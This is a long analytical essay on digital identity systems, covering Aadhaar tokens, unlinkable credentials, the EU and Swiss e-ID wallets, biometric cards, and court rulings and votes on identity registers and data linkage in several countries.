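In 2018, after more than a billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar, India added a similar feature to it. A resident can ask UIDAI for a 16-digit virtual number and give that to a phone company instead of her Aadhaar number. She can replace it whenever she likes. UIDAI looks up the matching Aadhaar number, verifies her identity, and sends the company a 72-character token. The company gets the same token each time she returns, so it can recognise her, but another company gets a different one. If both companies' customer lists are stolen, the thief can't use the tokens to match her records.

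UIDAI still lets "global" organisations, those the law requires to use Aadhaar, receive and store the number itself, while "local" ones get the token and limited personal details. The tokens therefore hide the number from some private companies but not from the welfare and tax offices whose files a state would most want to join. Delhi's order that its departments put an Aadhaar number beside every beneficiary directly contradicts the aim of hiding the number.

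The substitutes also came after phone companies and banks had spent much of 2017 collecting real Aadhaar numbers because the government told them to, and a new token doesn't erase a number that a company already has. Mehta, Patel and Das (2020), in *On Aadhaar Identity Management System*, point out that a provider with a table matching its own customer IDs to Aadhaar numbers can still track people, whatever ID it uses day to day. They also discuss an earlier proposal for a third party to issue temporary IDs, and ask what would happen if that third party colluded with a service provider.

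Their own proposal would have customers type their details into a portal run by one of UIDAI's regional offices, so that the shop or bank would see only a yes or no. This would hide the number from businesses, but the regional office would know who had been checked and which business had asked. UIDAI learns the same things when people use virtual numbers, because it has to link each one to a person to make the check.

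Nobody outside UIDAI can easily judge how widely virtual numbers and tokens are used in place of Aadhaar numbers. UIDAI's public dashboard counts Aadhaar numbers and identity checks, but not virtual numbers or the organisations restricted to tokens. People have little reason to generate a virtual number if a clerk asks for their Aadhaar number and the tax office already has it.

### Proofs that nobody can trace

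Anna can avoid a central check if she carries a signed credential on her phone. The simplest kind allows selective disclosure, which means she can reveal some details and hide others. The issuer takes each detail, such as her birth date or address, adds a random number to it and hashes the result. It then signs the list of hashes. To prove her age, Anna shows the shop the signed list, her birth date and its random number. The shop hashes the date and number together, finds the result on the list, and learns nothing about her address.

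But the signature and the hashes are the same each time she shows the credential, so they work like a serial number. Two shops that compare records can see that one person visited both, and if they share the signature with the issuer, it can look up her name. EFF, an American digital-rights group, calls this issuer-verifier collusion. The issuer can give her a batch of single-use credentials with different signatures, which stops the shops from linking her visits. But the issuer can still link them if the shops share the signatures, because it signed every credential in the batch.

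A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by never showing the signature. Small numbers can illustrate the basic idea. Anna has a secret number, 7, and everyone knows that 2⁷ leaves 13 when divided by 23. To prove that she knows the secret, she picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The shop replies with a random challenge, 3. She calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. The powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps in this arithmetic, so she subtracts 22 and sends 3. The shop checks that 2³, which uses her answer, and 16 × 13³, which uses its challenge, both leave 8 when divided by 23. Someone without the secret could prepare an answer only by guessing the challenge in advance. The shop can't work out the 7 from Anna's answer because it doesn't know the random 4.

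In an unlinkable credential, the numbers are enormous and Anna's secret includes the issuer's signature on her details. She proves that she has a valid signature and that the birth date it covers makes her an adult, without revealing the signature or the date. She uses new random numbers for each proof, so the shops and the issuer can't link two visits even if they pool everything they received.

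Cryptography can't keep a person anonymous if the details she shares identify her. Mole, Chalstrey and colleagues (2023) warn in *Digital identity architectures* that a credential protects people only if enough others could have shown the same thing. Thousands of people can prove that they are over 18, but perhaps only one person in a village can prove that she is a widow over 90 with a hunting licence. If she uses the credential in a shop, the shop's camera and her bank card may also identify her.

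Many important services also need to know who Sunita is, including the bank, phone company, health scheme and ration office in her imaginary authentication log. A signed credential would still help her, because they could check it without contacting UIDAI, leaving no central log of her week. But each would keep its own record, and officials could combine those records later.

### The EU wallet and the Swiss e-ID

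A 2024 EU regulation requires each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by late December 2026. Unless a user consents, the wallet must not let issuers or anyone else track what that user does with it. It must also support techniques that prevent a person's separate uses of the wallet from being linked when a service doesn't need to know who they are.

In June 2024 a group of cryptographers, including René Mayrhofer, told the European Commission that its technical plans fell short of these requirements. The plans used selective disclosure with ordinary signatures, so shops and issuers could still link people's visits. Issuing single-use credentials in batches would still let the issuer trace those visits. The cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials, a form of the zero-knowledge approach, which researchers had been developing for more than twenty years.

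The Commission had practical reasons for its choice. The secure chips in most phones can make ordinary signatures but not the newer kind, and governments approve only certain methods for official use. In 2025 Google published software that lets people prove in zero knowledge that they hold an ordinary signed credential. This removes part of the difficulty, because issuers can keep their signing systems. The EU's specifications nevertheless relied on batches of credentials at first and left zero-knowledge proofs for later. EFF complains that privacy protections in the standards for digital credentials are only suggestions.

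Countries are introducing the wallets at different times. Italy has let people carry a driving licence and health card in a national forerunner since late 2024, while Germany planned to launch its wallet in early January 2027, just after the deadline. Many Europeans will therefore start with credentials whose uses can't easily be linked by shops but can still be linked by issuers. An upgrade could fix this, but governments would have to choose to make it once the wallet is working.

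Switzerland's e-ID, which voters narrowly approved in 2025, has a similar first version. The federal government issues it free to an app on the user's phone. Shops and offices check the e-ID's signature using keys from a public register that holds no personal data, so the government doesn't learn from a check who used the e-ID or where. The government also chose to start with batches of single-use credentials, partly to stay compatible with the EU, and is funding work on stronger unlinkability. It publishes the app's source code, so outsiders can look for a function that reports people's activity.

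Mayrhofer and colleagues go further in their own design. They assume that issuers and those who check credentials may secretly share data, and they replace the phone with a "personal identity agent", a program that runs on a home server or in the cloud. A sensor recognises Anna's face at a door and contacts her agent, which can refuse the request before the door's operator learns anything about her. The prototype takes a few seconds, which is too slow for a busy station gate, and the researchers acknowledge that most people have neither the skill nor the desire to run such a service. They have formally proved that the basic protocol meets its security goals, but have not yet proved that it meets its privacy goals.

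### Fingerprints on a card

Biometrics can also stay with their owner. A phone with a fingerprint reader compares the finger with a template stored in its own secure chip. If they match, the chip signs a message that a bank can check without receiving the fingerprint. German identity cards hold two fingerprints on the chip, and the issuing office must delete its copy after handing over the card. A border officer can compare a traveller's fingerprints with those on her card, but the police can't use the card system to identify an unknown person by fingerprint, because there is no central collection of cardholders' fingerprints to search.

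Germany protects facial images less than fingerprints. Local offices keep the photographs from identity cards, and since 2017 the law has let police and intelligence agencies retrieve them automatically. A design that keeps only fingerprints off government servers therefore does little to prevent facial recognition searches.

Confirmed leaks show what a thief can gain from a central register. In March 2024 investigators told Pakistan's interior ministry that data on 2.7 million people had leaked from NADRA between 2019 and 2023, through offices in Multan, Peshawar and Karachi. In India, UIDAI acknowledged in 2017 that more than 200 government websites had published people's Aadhaar details. In January 2018 a reporter from The Tribune paid an agent 500 rupees for a login that let her see the name, address and photograph linked to any Aadhaar number she entered. UIDAI said that someone had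 misused a search tool meant for officials handling complaints, and that nobody had accessed the biometric data.

These cases don't show that thieves have copied Indians' fingerprints or iris scans, and UIDAI says that no biometric data has ever leaked from its central database. But in 2015 hackers stole the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from the US government's personnel office, and people can't replace stolen fingerprints the way they can replace passwords.

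The thieves in Pakistan and India also didn't need to break any encryption. In *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications*, Agrawal, Singh and colleagues (2020) argue that insiders are the biggest threat to public databases, and that encryption is weak protection against them if the same authority holds the data and the keys. They consider punishment after the event largely ineffective, because victims often can't trace the harm to its source. They propose that the system itself should enforce access limits under an independent regulator. Mole and colleagues describe another Indian case from 2018, in which a cheap software patch, shared in WhatsApp groups, let people bypass the biometric checks at enrolment and create unauthorised Aadhaar numbers.

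A thief who wants fingerprints from ID cards has to steal the cards and defeat each chip, unless all the chips have the same flaw. *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* (Diehm and Royer, 2025), which fiercely attacks digital identity, says that a weakness in over 750,000 Estonian ID cards went unnoticed for three years. The weakness made it possible to work out a card's secret signing key from its public key. Estonia knew of no case of anyone doing this, and most holders could fix their cards with an update.

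A state that keeps biometrics only on cards can't search for duplicates. If Anna applies again under another name, the state has no stored fingerprint to compare with hers. Germany accepts this drawback because it has reliable birth and address registers. In India, many people had no birth certificate when Aadhaar began, and the government wanted above all to stop one person from drawing two rations. If it had deleted the biometrics after enrolment, it couldn't have compared later applicants with them. A country that wants biometric deduplication therefore has to keep a searchable collection.

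### A government that can change the software

A determined government can get around all five designs. They differ in what it would have to do and whose help it would need.

| Design | What the government could order | Who or what could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases with a logged exchange | Copy the databases into one place, or leave its own searches out of the log | Staff at each agency, and at the office that runs the log |
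| A different number in each area | Use the secret key to calculate everyone's numbers | The few people who control the key |
| Aadhaar's virtual numbers and tokens | Match them to people in UIDAI's own records | Staff at UIDAI |
| Unlinkable credentials | Release an app update that reports each use | Outside experts who inspect the app, and people who refuse the update |
| Fingerprints only on cards | Keep a copy when people apply for their next card | The years it takes for everyone to renew |

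Not holding data constrains a government more than keeping it in a locked database. If cards last ten years and renewals are evenly spread, a government that starts copying fingerprints today as people renew their cards will have those of about a fifth of adults after two years. It may face an election before it has most of them. With Austria's numbers or Aadhaar's tokens, the information needed to link the files already exists, and a government could use it within days if a handful of people cooperated.

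Diehm and Royer think accountability was never a real safeguard. They point to the United States, where Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency gained access to federal records in 2025 and the government built a searchable citizenship database. Their example is a fair warning that logs only help if somebody with power reads them and objects. But it doesn't show that such safeguards are useless everywhere. In Estonia, ministers closed their own police force's access because it had not joined the tracker. The two countries had different institutions and governments, so the comparison is weak evidence about the software.

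Mayrhofer and colleagues don't claim that their design would stop a hostile state either. They assume that issuers won't create fake credentials in someone else's name and that the secure hardware works as promised. A government that issues the credentials could create such fakes without tampering with anyone's phone.

None of the five designs stops the state from cancelling someone's identity. A wallet can hide where Anna uses her credential, but the issuer can still revoke it or refuse to replace it when it expires. Single-use credentials make this easier, because the phone has to keep requesting new ones from the issuer. A Pakistani whose card NADRA had blocked would be no better off with an unlinkable version of it. Credentials that last for ten years, and that banks accept without checking for revocation, would give people some protection, but they would also let a thief use a stolen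 one for longer.

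## Court rulings, repeals and votes on identity databases

Between 2010 and 2025, courts, parliaments or voters in India, Kenya, Jamaica, Mauritius, the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Switzerland forbade an identity register, had one destroyed, or limited who could demand its ID numbers. Several of these governments then tried again with a new law, a new name or a voluntary version, so each decision should be judged by how much of it still applied a few years later.

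### The proportionality test

Judges in India, Jamaica and Mauritius all used some form of the proportionality test, which asks whether a measure restricts a right more than its purpose can justify. The London-based Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Mauritius, broke the test into four questions in the Privy Council's *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius and another* (2016):

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
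2. Does the measure actually help to achieve the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved it?
4. Is the harm to people's rights out of proportion to the likely benefit?

India's Supreme Court rejected a rule that everyone must link their mobile number to Aadhaar. The government wanted to stop terrorists and criminals from using anonymous SIM cards, which is an important aim, and the rule would probably have helped. The Court rejected it largely because phone companies could have checked other documents, and because more than a billion people would have given up some privacy to stop a few from misusing their phones.

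The third question often decides the case, and the answer can depend on who has the burden of proof. In Mauritius, a law made in the interests of public order stands unless someone shows that it is not reasonably justifiable in a democratic society. In Jamaica, the judges put the burden on the government. They found that its witness had not explained how much personal data an identity system needs, and counted that against the law.

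### India's privacy judgment

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012, when no act of parliament authorized it. The government replied that India's constitution contains no right to privacy, and two old Supreme Court judgments seemed to support that position.

On 24 August 2017 nine judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud wrote, for himself and three others, that the right has limits but that any law restricting it must be fair, just and reasonable. Aadhaar continued as before, but the government now had to justify it. Indian lawyers still rely on the judgment when they challenge state surveillance.

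### The Aadhaar judgment of 2018

Five judges upheld Aadhaar by four to one on 26 September 2018. Deccan Herald reports that the majority's first ground was that the system collects only minimal biometric information. The majority also found that UIDAI does not learn why someone's identity is being checked and that the information stays in separate silos. They weighed this seemingly small intrusion against the benefit of getting food and money to poor people, and according to Scroll.in, the "minimal inroads" argument decided the matter in Aadhaar's favour.

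This reasoning is more convincing for a single identity check than for Sunita's whole log or the files that officials can link using her number. The finding about silos is especially weak now that Delhi has told its departments to record an Aadhaar number for every beneficiary.

The majority did remove or rewrite several parts of the scheme. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act* lists most of the changes, and parliament has since altered some of them again:

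| Rule before the judgment | What the court decided | Position since |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and individuals could use Aadhaar checks under a contract | Struck down | Companies can get approval under a 2019 law and 2025 rules |
| Customers had to link bank accounts and SIM cards to Aadhaar | Struck down | Voluntary since 2019 |
| UIDAI kept authentication records for five years | Cut to six months | Six months |
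| A joint secretary, a senior civil servant, could order disclosure for national security | Struck down, with a call for a judge to be involved | A secretary, one of the most senior civil servants, can order it without a judge |
| Only UIDAI could start a prosecution under the Aadhaar Act | Recommended that victims be able to complain | Victims can complain about some offences |
| Taxpayers had to link their tax number to Aadhaar | Upheld | Still compulsory |

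The six-month limit is a real gain because officials can't search deleted entries, but it applies only to UIDAI's own log. The 2016 regulations required organisations that request checks to keep their logs for two years and then archive them for another five. An official could therefore reconstruct some of what UIDAI has deleted by asking each organisation separately.

### A dissent that could have deleted the register

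Chandrachud would have struck down the entire Aadhaar Act. Bar and Bench reports that he objected to making people use Aadhaar to get benefits and to the way the Act became law. The government had presented it as a money bill, a type of bill meant for taxes and public spending, which India's upper house can delay for two weeks but cannot block. The government had no majority in that house. Chandrachud also wanted an independent regulator, because the Act left UIDAI to police a system it ran.

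His unusual remedy was to have all the Aadhaar data destroyed unless the government enacted a suitable new law within a year. The government would then have needed to win votes in parliament to keep the register, which survives by default under the majority's ruling. It might well have won them, given how many people already depended on Aadhaar for their rations. But the upper house would have had a real vote this time, and it could have demanded stronger safeguards in return.

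Deletion would also have been harder than it sounds, because banks, phone companies and welfare offices had already copied the numbers into their files. Even if UIDAI had wiped its own servers, those organizations could still have used the numbers to join records. A thorough deletion order would have had to cover the copies too.

The Supreme Court later dismissed petitions to review the 2018 judgment, according to Supreme Court Observer. Chandrachud dissented from that decision as well.

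### How companies regained access to Aadhaar

The government started to reverse the limits on private companies less than six months after the judgment. Its 2019 ordinance, which parliament then turned into an act, removed the section that the court had partly struck down and gave companies another way to use Aadhaar. A company may now carry out Aadhaar checks if UIDAI is satisfied with its privacy and security standards. In addition, either an act of parliament must permit the checks or the government must approve their purpose as being in the interest of the state.

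At first the government approved purposes mainly for public bodies. On 31 January 2025 it extended this route to private bodies, and the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) says online shopping, travel, tourism, hospitality and health services would benefit. Mondaq's *Aadhaar authentication for private entities* notes that the rules include an approval process. A hotel chain, for example, would apply to the relevant ministry and explain how its checks serve a permitted purpose. These purposes include "ease of living" and "spread of knowledge", which later appeared in Delhi's notification for its citizen-data platform.

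The government can fairly argue that it answered the court's objections to companies using Aadhaar by private contract and to compulsory linking without an adequate law. The new checks have a legal basis, and customers must agree to them. But the court had also worried about companies exploiting people's biometric and personal information, and a purpose as vague as "ease of living" does little to prevent that. Consent is also a weak safeguard if every hotel in town has built its check-in around Aadhaar. S. G. Vombatkere, a retired general, and Bezwada Wilson, a human rights campaigner, challenged the 2019 changes in the Supreme Court that year.

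### Kenya's register under two names

Kenya's parliament created a national register in 2018 through a long bill that amended many unrelated laws. Everyone would get a Huduma Namba, or "service number", and the law allowed officials to collect people's DNA and the GPS coordinates of their homes. Two human rights bodies and the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity cards, challenged the law. By the time the High Court ruled, officials said they had registered about 37 million people.

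In January 2020 three judges struck down the collection of DNA and home coordinates as intrusive and unnecessary. They let the rest of the scheme proceed on condition that the state first adopted comprehensive rules. The government issued regulations that October and announced in November that it would start distributing cards.

Katiba Institute, a group that promotes Kenya's constitution, went back to court. Kenya's Data Protection Act requires a risk assessment before anyone processes personal data in a way likely to threaten people's rights, and the government hadn't done one. Its lawyers said the Act didn't apply because officials had collected the data before it came into force. In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah disagreed, cancelled the rollout of the cards and ordered an assessment, but he did not order the state to delete the data.

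William Ruto's government, elected in 2022, dropped the Huduma name and introduced Maisha Namba, a number that each person keeps from birth to death. The High Court suspended this scheme in December 2023, again after a complaint about the missing assessment, but lifted the suspension in February 2024. Kenyans who apply for an identity card now receive a Maisha card. The rulings kept DNA out of the 2018 scheme and delayed a national number by several years, but didn't prevent one. When judges tell a government to complete a procedure, it usually does so eventually, or at least does enough to continue.

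### Jamaica strikes down a compulsory system

Jamaica's parliament made 268 amendments to its National Identification and Registration Act and passed it in November 2017 while the opposition was absent, according to a timeline in the Jamaica Gleaner (2019). Julian Robinson, the opposition party's general secretary, sued in May 2018. His party supported a national identity system in principle but objected to this one.

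Jamaica's identification law made it an offence to refuse to enrol without a reasonable excuse. People would also have had to produce their number or card to get goods or services from a public body, even if they had a valid passport. In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), Chief Justice Bryan Sykes of the Supreme Court wrote that the only advantages he could see in compulsion were faster enrolment and probably more people on file. He found no evidence that existing identity documents had become unreliable or that a voluntary scheme would fail.

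Sykes also considered what the state could do with the register. The enrolment form required people's other official numbers, including those for tax, passports, voting and the national health fund, which would have made it easy to join the files. The attorney general argued that Jamaicans already gave the state this information. Sykes answered that no single number had linked the information before, and that the attorney general had underestimated the power the state would gain from linked databases and "analysis driven by algorithms". Such analysis could generate new information about people that they had never agreed to provide. Of the judges quoted here, Sykes came closest to the worry about AI, though he was writing before language models could read a country's files cheaply.

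The court also found the law's safeguards inadequate. The law gave outside organisations access to the database when asking the authority to confirm someone's identity would have been enough. If they misused the information, the maximum fine was 500,000 Jamaican dollars, then less than US$4,000, which Sykes thought a company might treat as a cost of doing business. Nobody had a duty to audit the authority. On the need for an independent regulator, Sykes preferred Chandrachud's dissent to the Indian majority's view, and the dissent helped to decide the Jamaican case.

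He was too generous to Aadhaar in other respects. Relying on the Indian majority's findings, he listed more than a dozen differences between the two systems, calling Aadhaar voluntary and writing that it made linking and profiling across government databases impossible. By then, India already required Aadhaar for tax numbers and many benefits, and Telangana was profiling its residents with or without Aadhaar.

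On 12 April 2019 the court declared the whole Act void because the rest could not stand without the unconstitutional parts (Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019)). The government had not yet brought the Act into force, so it had no national register to dismantle.

### Jamaica's voluntary card and the hurricane

Jamaica's Parliament passed a replacement law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary. OpenGlobalRights' *Reforming digital identification in Jamaica’s low-trust environment* quotes the minister responsible, Dana Morris Dixon, calling the card "voluntary, voluntary, voluntary" in April 2024.

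Take-up has been slow. About 2,300 people enrolled in April 2026, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist* (2026). The government wants 100,000 enrolments by the end of the financial year, but at April's rate it would get fewer than 28,000 in twelve months. All ten members of the bankers' association now accept the card, and the law requires public bodies to accept it. That duty makes the card more useful but doesn't by itself force anyone to enrol.

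The government then required people to register to get help after Hurricane Melissa, which struck the island in October 2025. The Jamaica Gleaner's *RELIEF LAWSUIT* (2026) reported on 27 November that Jeffrey Shuttleworth, a pastor, has asked the Supreme Court to cancel this requirement. The case will test whether a voluntary card can be a condition of disaster relief.

The prime minister, Andrew Holness, says the numbers would combat fraud and stop officials from duplicating work. Those are sensible aims, since someone could otherwise claim the same roofing grant twice. But RJR News' *NIA Wary Of NIDs Requirement For Receiving Hurricane Relief* reports that the auditor general's concerns about the disaster agency involved its accountability, stock records and purchasing, and a recipient's identity number would not fix any of those. Gavin Myers, head of the watchdog National Integrity Action,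 said demanding strict identification after a disaster slows relief and is generally seen as counterproductive.

If the government wins, Jamaica could end up like India, with a card that is voluntary in law but hard for poor people to refuse. The 2019 judgment still helps Shuttleworth, because Sykes objected to making people produce a number for public services when they had other good identification. However, he was ruling on an earlier law that imposed criminal penalties on people who chose not to enrol, and the new law dropped those penalties.

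### Fingerprints in Mauritius

In 2013, Mauritius introduced an identity card that stored its holder's fingerprints on a chip. The state also kept the fingerprints in a central register. Maharajah Madhewoo, who refused to apply for the card, challenged the taking and storage of fingerprints. By the time the Supreme Court heard his case in September 2014, more than 850,000 people had applied, about two-thirds of the population.

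In May 2015, the court ruled partly in his favour. It allowed the state to take fingerprints for the card because this helped prevent identity fraud and interfered with people's rights only to a limited degree. But it ruled against keeping the fingerprints in the register because the data protection law let too many people obtain the data too easily, without a judge controlling their access.

The government complied. Its lawyers told the Privy Council that officials now destroyed a person's fingerprints after issuing the card, keeping only a mathematical description of them on the chip. The state had not issued any machines that could read this description. A court was able to change a system that most adults had already joined because the cards still worked without the central collection of fingerprints.

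The ruling left open the possibility of restoring a central fingerprint database. In 2016 the Privy Council dismissed Madhewoo's appeal over the remaining parts of the scheme and corrected the wording of the Supreme Court's order to say that storing fingerprints centrally is permissible "in principle". It also noted that, without central storage, the state would find it harder to catch people applying twice. Mauritius passed a new data protection act in 2017, so a government that wanted to restore central storage could argue that the safeguards are now good enough.

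Madhewoo then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. It sided with him in 2021 and went further than the courts. The Committee's *Mauritius* (2021) found that even storing fingerprints on the card violated his privacy, because the state had not sufficiently guaranteed the data's security. Two members dissented, according to the Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021). The Committee cannot enforce its findings, and no one in Mauritius had to return their card.

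*I.D. Card Findings* (2021), by LALIT, a Mauritian left-wing party that opposed the cards, welcomed the decision but called the biometric photograph the "elephant in room". The party had a point, because keeping fingerprints off government servers does little to prevent face searches. The same is true of German identity cards.

### Britain shreds its register

The UK's Identity Cards Act of 2006 set up a National Identity Register that would have held fingerprints, photographs and a record of each time an organisation checked a person's identity. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both campaigned against it, and they repealed the Act after forming a coalition government in 2010. The repeal law gave officials two months to destroy the register. In February 2011 a minister, Damian Green, helped feed its hard disks into an industrial shredder.

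About 15,000 people had bought a card before the repeal, and they lost the £30 they had each paid. Almost nobody else noticed the change, because no bank, hospital or benefits office depended on the register. Many residents from outside Europe still had to get biometric permits under a separate law, so the repeal did less for them than for British citizens.

Destroying data limits later governments more than repeal alone does. If the coalition had cancelled the cards and kept the disks, a later parliament could have revived the register with a short bill. Because the disks were shredded, it would have to persuade or compel people to enrol again. The Taliban, by contrast, inherited the Afghan government's payroll records intact. The British state still kept a large collection of faces in its passport and driving licence photographs, and police can run face searches on the passport pictures.

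Keir Starmer's Labour government tried again in September 2025. To make it harder to work in the country illegally, it announced a digital ID that everyone would need to prove their right to take a job. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it on parliament's website. In January 2026 the government made the ID optional. Employers will still have to check that new workers have the right to work, but workers can prove it in other ways, such as with a passport.

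The 2010 repeal of Britain's identity card law could not have stopped Starmer's digital ID plan, because one parliament cannot bind the next. Public opposition did more to hinder the plan, though the earlier fight over identity cards probably made that opposition easier to organise. Even a voluntary digital ID could become hard to refuse, as India's Aadhaar did.

### A suspended card in Taiwan

Taiwan gives every citizen an identity number and a paper card, backed by a household register. In 2005 its constitutional court struck down a law that made people give fingerprints to get a new card. The judges said the state had not shown a sufficient public interest in collecting everyone's prints.

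The government later planned to replace the paper cards with electronic ones that people could also use to sign in to online services, starting with a trial in the city of Hsinchu in January 2021. Researchers and civil society groups feared that hackers, especially from China, would attack the system. They also objected that no specific law governed the card or the records its use would create. On 21 January the cabinet suspended the project until parliament passed such a law.

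Taiwanese people still use the paper card. The suspension stopped a new source of records about where people used their identity, but the household register and the national number continued. The 2005 ruling on fingerprints is the stronger protection, because the suspension was the government's own decision, which it could have reversed without asking a court or the voters.

### Switzerland votes twice

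In Switzerland, opponents of a new law can force a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. They did so when parliament passed a law that would have let private companies issue electronic identities using personal data from the government. The companies most interested included banks and insurers. Many opponents said only the state should issue proof of identity, and on 7 March 2021, 64% of voters rejected the law.

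Within days, members of parliament from across the political spectrum called for a state-run version. The government agreed and spent the next few years designing the phone-based e-ID, publishing its plans and asking for comments. The new law makes the e-ID voluntary. Opponents still collected enough signatures to force another vote, and on 28 September 2025 voters approved the law with 50.4% in favour.

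Besides delaying the project, the first vote changed who would issue the e-ID and where its data would be stored, because politicians knew that voters could reject it again. The narrow second result suggests the politicians were right to worry. Almost half of voters still rejected a system that had adopted much of what the earlier campaigners wanted, so a government that tried to make the e-ID compulsory would struggle.

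### Which checks held

| Check | What happened afterwards | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India: right to privacy, 2017 | The court itself upheld most of Aadhaar a year later | Narrowed |
| India: limit on company use, 2018 | Parliament created a new route, and ministers widened it in 2025 | Bypassed |
| India: a judge's role in security disclosures, 2018 | Parliament chose a more senior civil servant instead | Bypassed |
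| India: six-month limit on UIDAI's log, 2018 | UIDAI cut its storage time, but other organisations keep their own logs | Held, for UIDAI only |
| Kenya: safeguards before rollout, 2020 and 2021 | The government started again under a new name | Narrowed |
| Jamaica: ban on compulsory enrolment, 2019 | The government tied hurricane relief to enrolment | Narrowed, with a case pending |
| Mauritius: ban on central fingerprint storage, 2015 | Officials removed the fingerprints, though a new law could allow them | Held |
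| UK: repeal and destruction of the register, 2010–11 | A later government proposed a compulsory digital ID, then made it optional | Held |
| Taiwan: suspension of the electronic card, 2021 | The government left the paper card in use | Held, but barely tested |
| Switzerland: rejection of private e-IDs, 2021 | The government redesigned the system and won a second vote | Held |

Most of the checks that lasted kept the state from holding certain data at all. A British government that wanted the old register back would have to enrol people again, and Mauritius would have to retake the fingerprints it destroyed. The public would notice either effort. The checks that officials bypassed or narrowed mostly left the data in place and limited who could use it or how. India's parliament was able to reopen Aadhaar to companies with a few changes to the law, without anyone having to enrol again.

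Timing also mattered. Swiss voters and the Taiwanese cabinet acted before the new systems were in general use, and Britain had issued only about 15,000 cards. In India, UIDAI had enrolled more than a billion people before the court ruled, and many of them needed Aadhaar to get food rations. A judge who shut down the system would have had to explain how they would get their rations the next day. Mauritius is the main exception, but the court there removed a part of the system that the cards could work without.

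Blocking an identity database early isn't enough if the government can introduce a softer version later. Jamaica's judges stopped the first law before anyone had enrolled, yet the pressure to register has returned through hurricane relief. In Britain and Switzerland, opponents were still organised when the government tried again, and they had a way to make politicians listen. Those countries also have competitive elections and governments that generally obey the law, which may explain the outcomes better than the form of any particular check. A court order to delete a register would protect people much less in Myanmar, where the army controls the bodies that hear appeals.

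## Laws against joining records and automated profiling

The United States has no national identity card and no register of all residents. Yet between May 2025 and September 2026, officials checked the citizenship of more than 65 million voters, using records that the Social Security Administration keeps to pay pensions and benefits. A ban on identity cards would not have prevented this, because the checks did not require a card.

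Purpose limitation might have prevented it. This rule bars officials from using data collected for one purpose for a different one without fresh legal authority. The health scheme that pays for Sunita's treatment could use her record to pay the hospital, but couldn't give it to the police just because they would find it useful. The rule applies whether officials join the files by a national number, by name and birth date, or by a face, so they can't get around it with better matching software.

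A weakness of limiting records to their original purpose is that the records stay where they are and somebody has to decide what counts as the same purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows further uses that are not "incompatible" with the original one. The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets agencies share records for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the reason for collecting them. A government that wants to join two files will usually argue that the new use is compatible, or pass a law allowing it.

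### Germany's census and its police software

West Germany planned to hold a census on 27 April 1983. Many people called for a boycott, partly because local councils could use the answers to correct their registers of residents. Two Hamburg lawyers, Maja Stadler-Euler and Gisela Wild, were among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which stopped the census two weeks before it was due to start.

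That December, the Court let the state ask almost all its questions but struck down the rules for comparing the answers with the residents' registers and passing them to other authorities. The judges reasoned that computers had made every piece of data potentially important, because its significance depends on what someone can combine it with. They also thought that people who expect officials to record their attendance at a meeting may stay at home. They concluded that people have a right to "informational self-determination". A law can limit this right, but it has to specify what the data is for. The census went ahead in 1987 under a revised law.

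Under a more precise test that the Court set in 2016, the police may use data for a new purpose only if the law could have let them collect it again, by the same means, for that purpose. Police may bug a flat only in very serious cases, so they can't use the recordings to solve a bicycle theft.

Software that searches many files at once is harder to regulate, because the police may hold each file lawfully and still learn something new by combining them. Since 2017 police in the state of Hesse have used hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It searches several police databases, which also hold data on witnesses and victims, and displays links between people, addresses and vehicles.

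On 16 February 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Hesse law behind the platform was unconstitutional, along with a similar law in Hamburg. It held that police need a stronger reason for a search the more data they include and the more open-ended their methods are, but it didn't ban the software. If police can search nearly everything by any method, they need facts that point to a specific danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. Hesse's law had let them analyse the data to prevent a long list of crimes without such facts. A parliament can set a lower threshold if it restricts the data and the methods. The judges also warned that self-learning systems need extra safeguards because they may reach conclusions that nobody can trace.

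The Court let Hesse keep using the platform, with restrictions, until 30 September 2023, and the state passed a new version of the law that summer. Bavaria passed a similar law in 2024, and police in Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025, months before their state parliament allowed them to use the software. At the federal level, the upper house blocked a bill in October 2024 that would have let the federal criminal police analyse data in a similar way, but the next interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, drafted new bills in 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, which organised the Hesse case, has filed complaints against the laws of North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria.

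The software kept spreading after the 2023 ruling, but the ruling forced parliaments to specify which files the police may search and when. It also gave opponents a standard to hold parliaments to.

Germany has moved further from the 1983 judgment on identity numbers. The judges warned that one number for every register would be a decisive step towards cataloguing the whole person. In 2021 parliament decided to add the tax number, introduced only for tax purposes, to about fifty other registers. Offices in different areas of government must exchange data through an intermediary, and residents are supposed to be able to see the exchanges. Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, had serious constitutional doubts about the plan.

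### The Dutch welfare-risk system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. A 2014 decree listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could combine, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. Officials replaced names with codes, joined the files and compared them with a secret risk model. They restored the names of people who matched the model and sent their data for further analysis, which could lead to a "risk report". Cities used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

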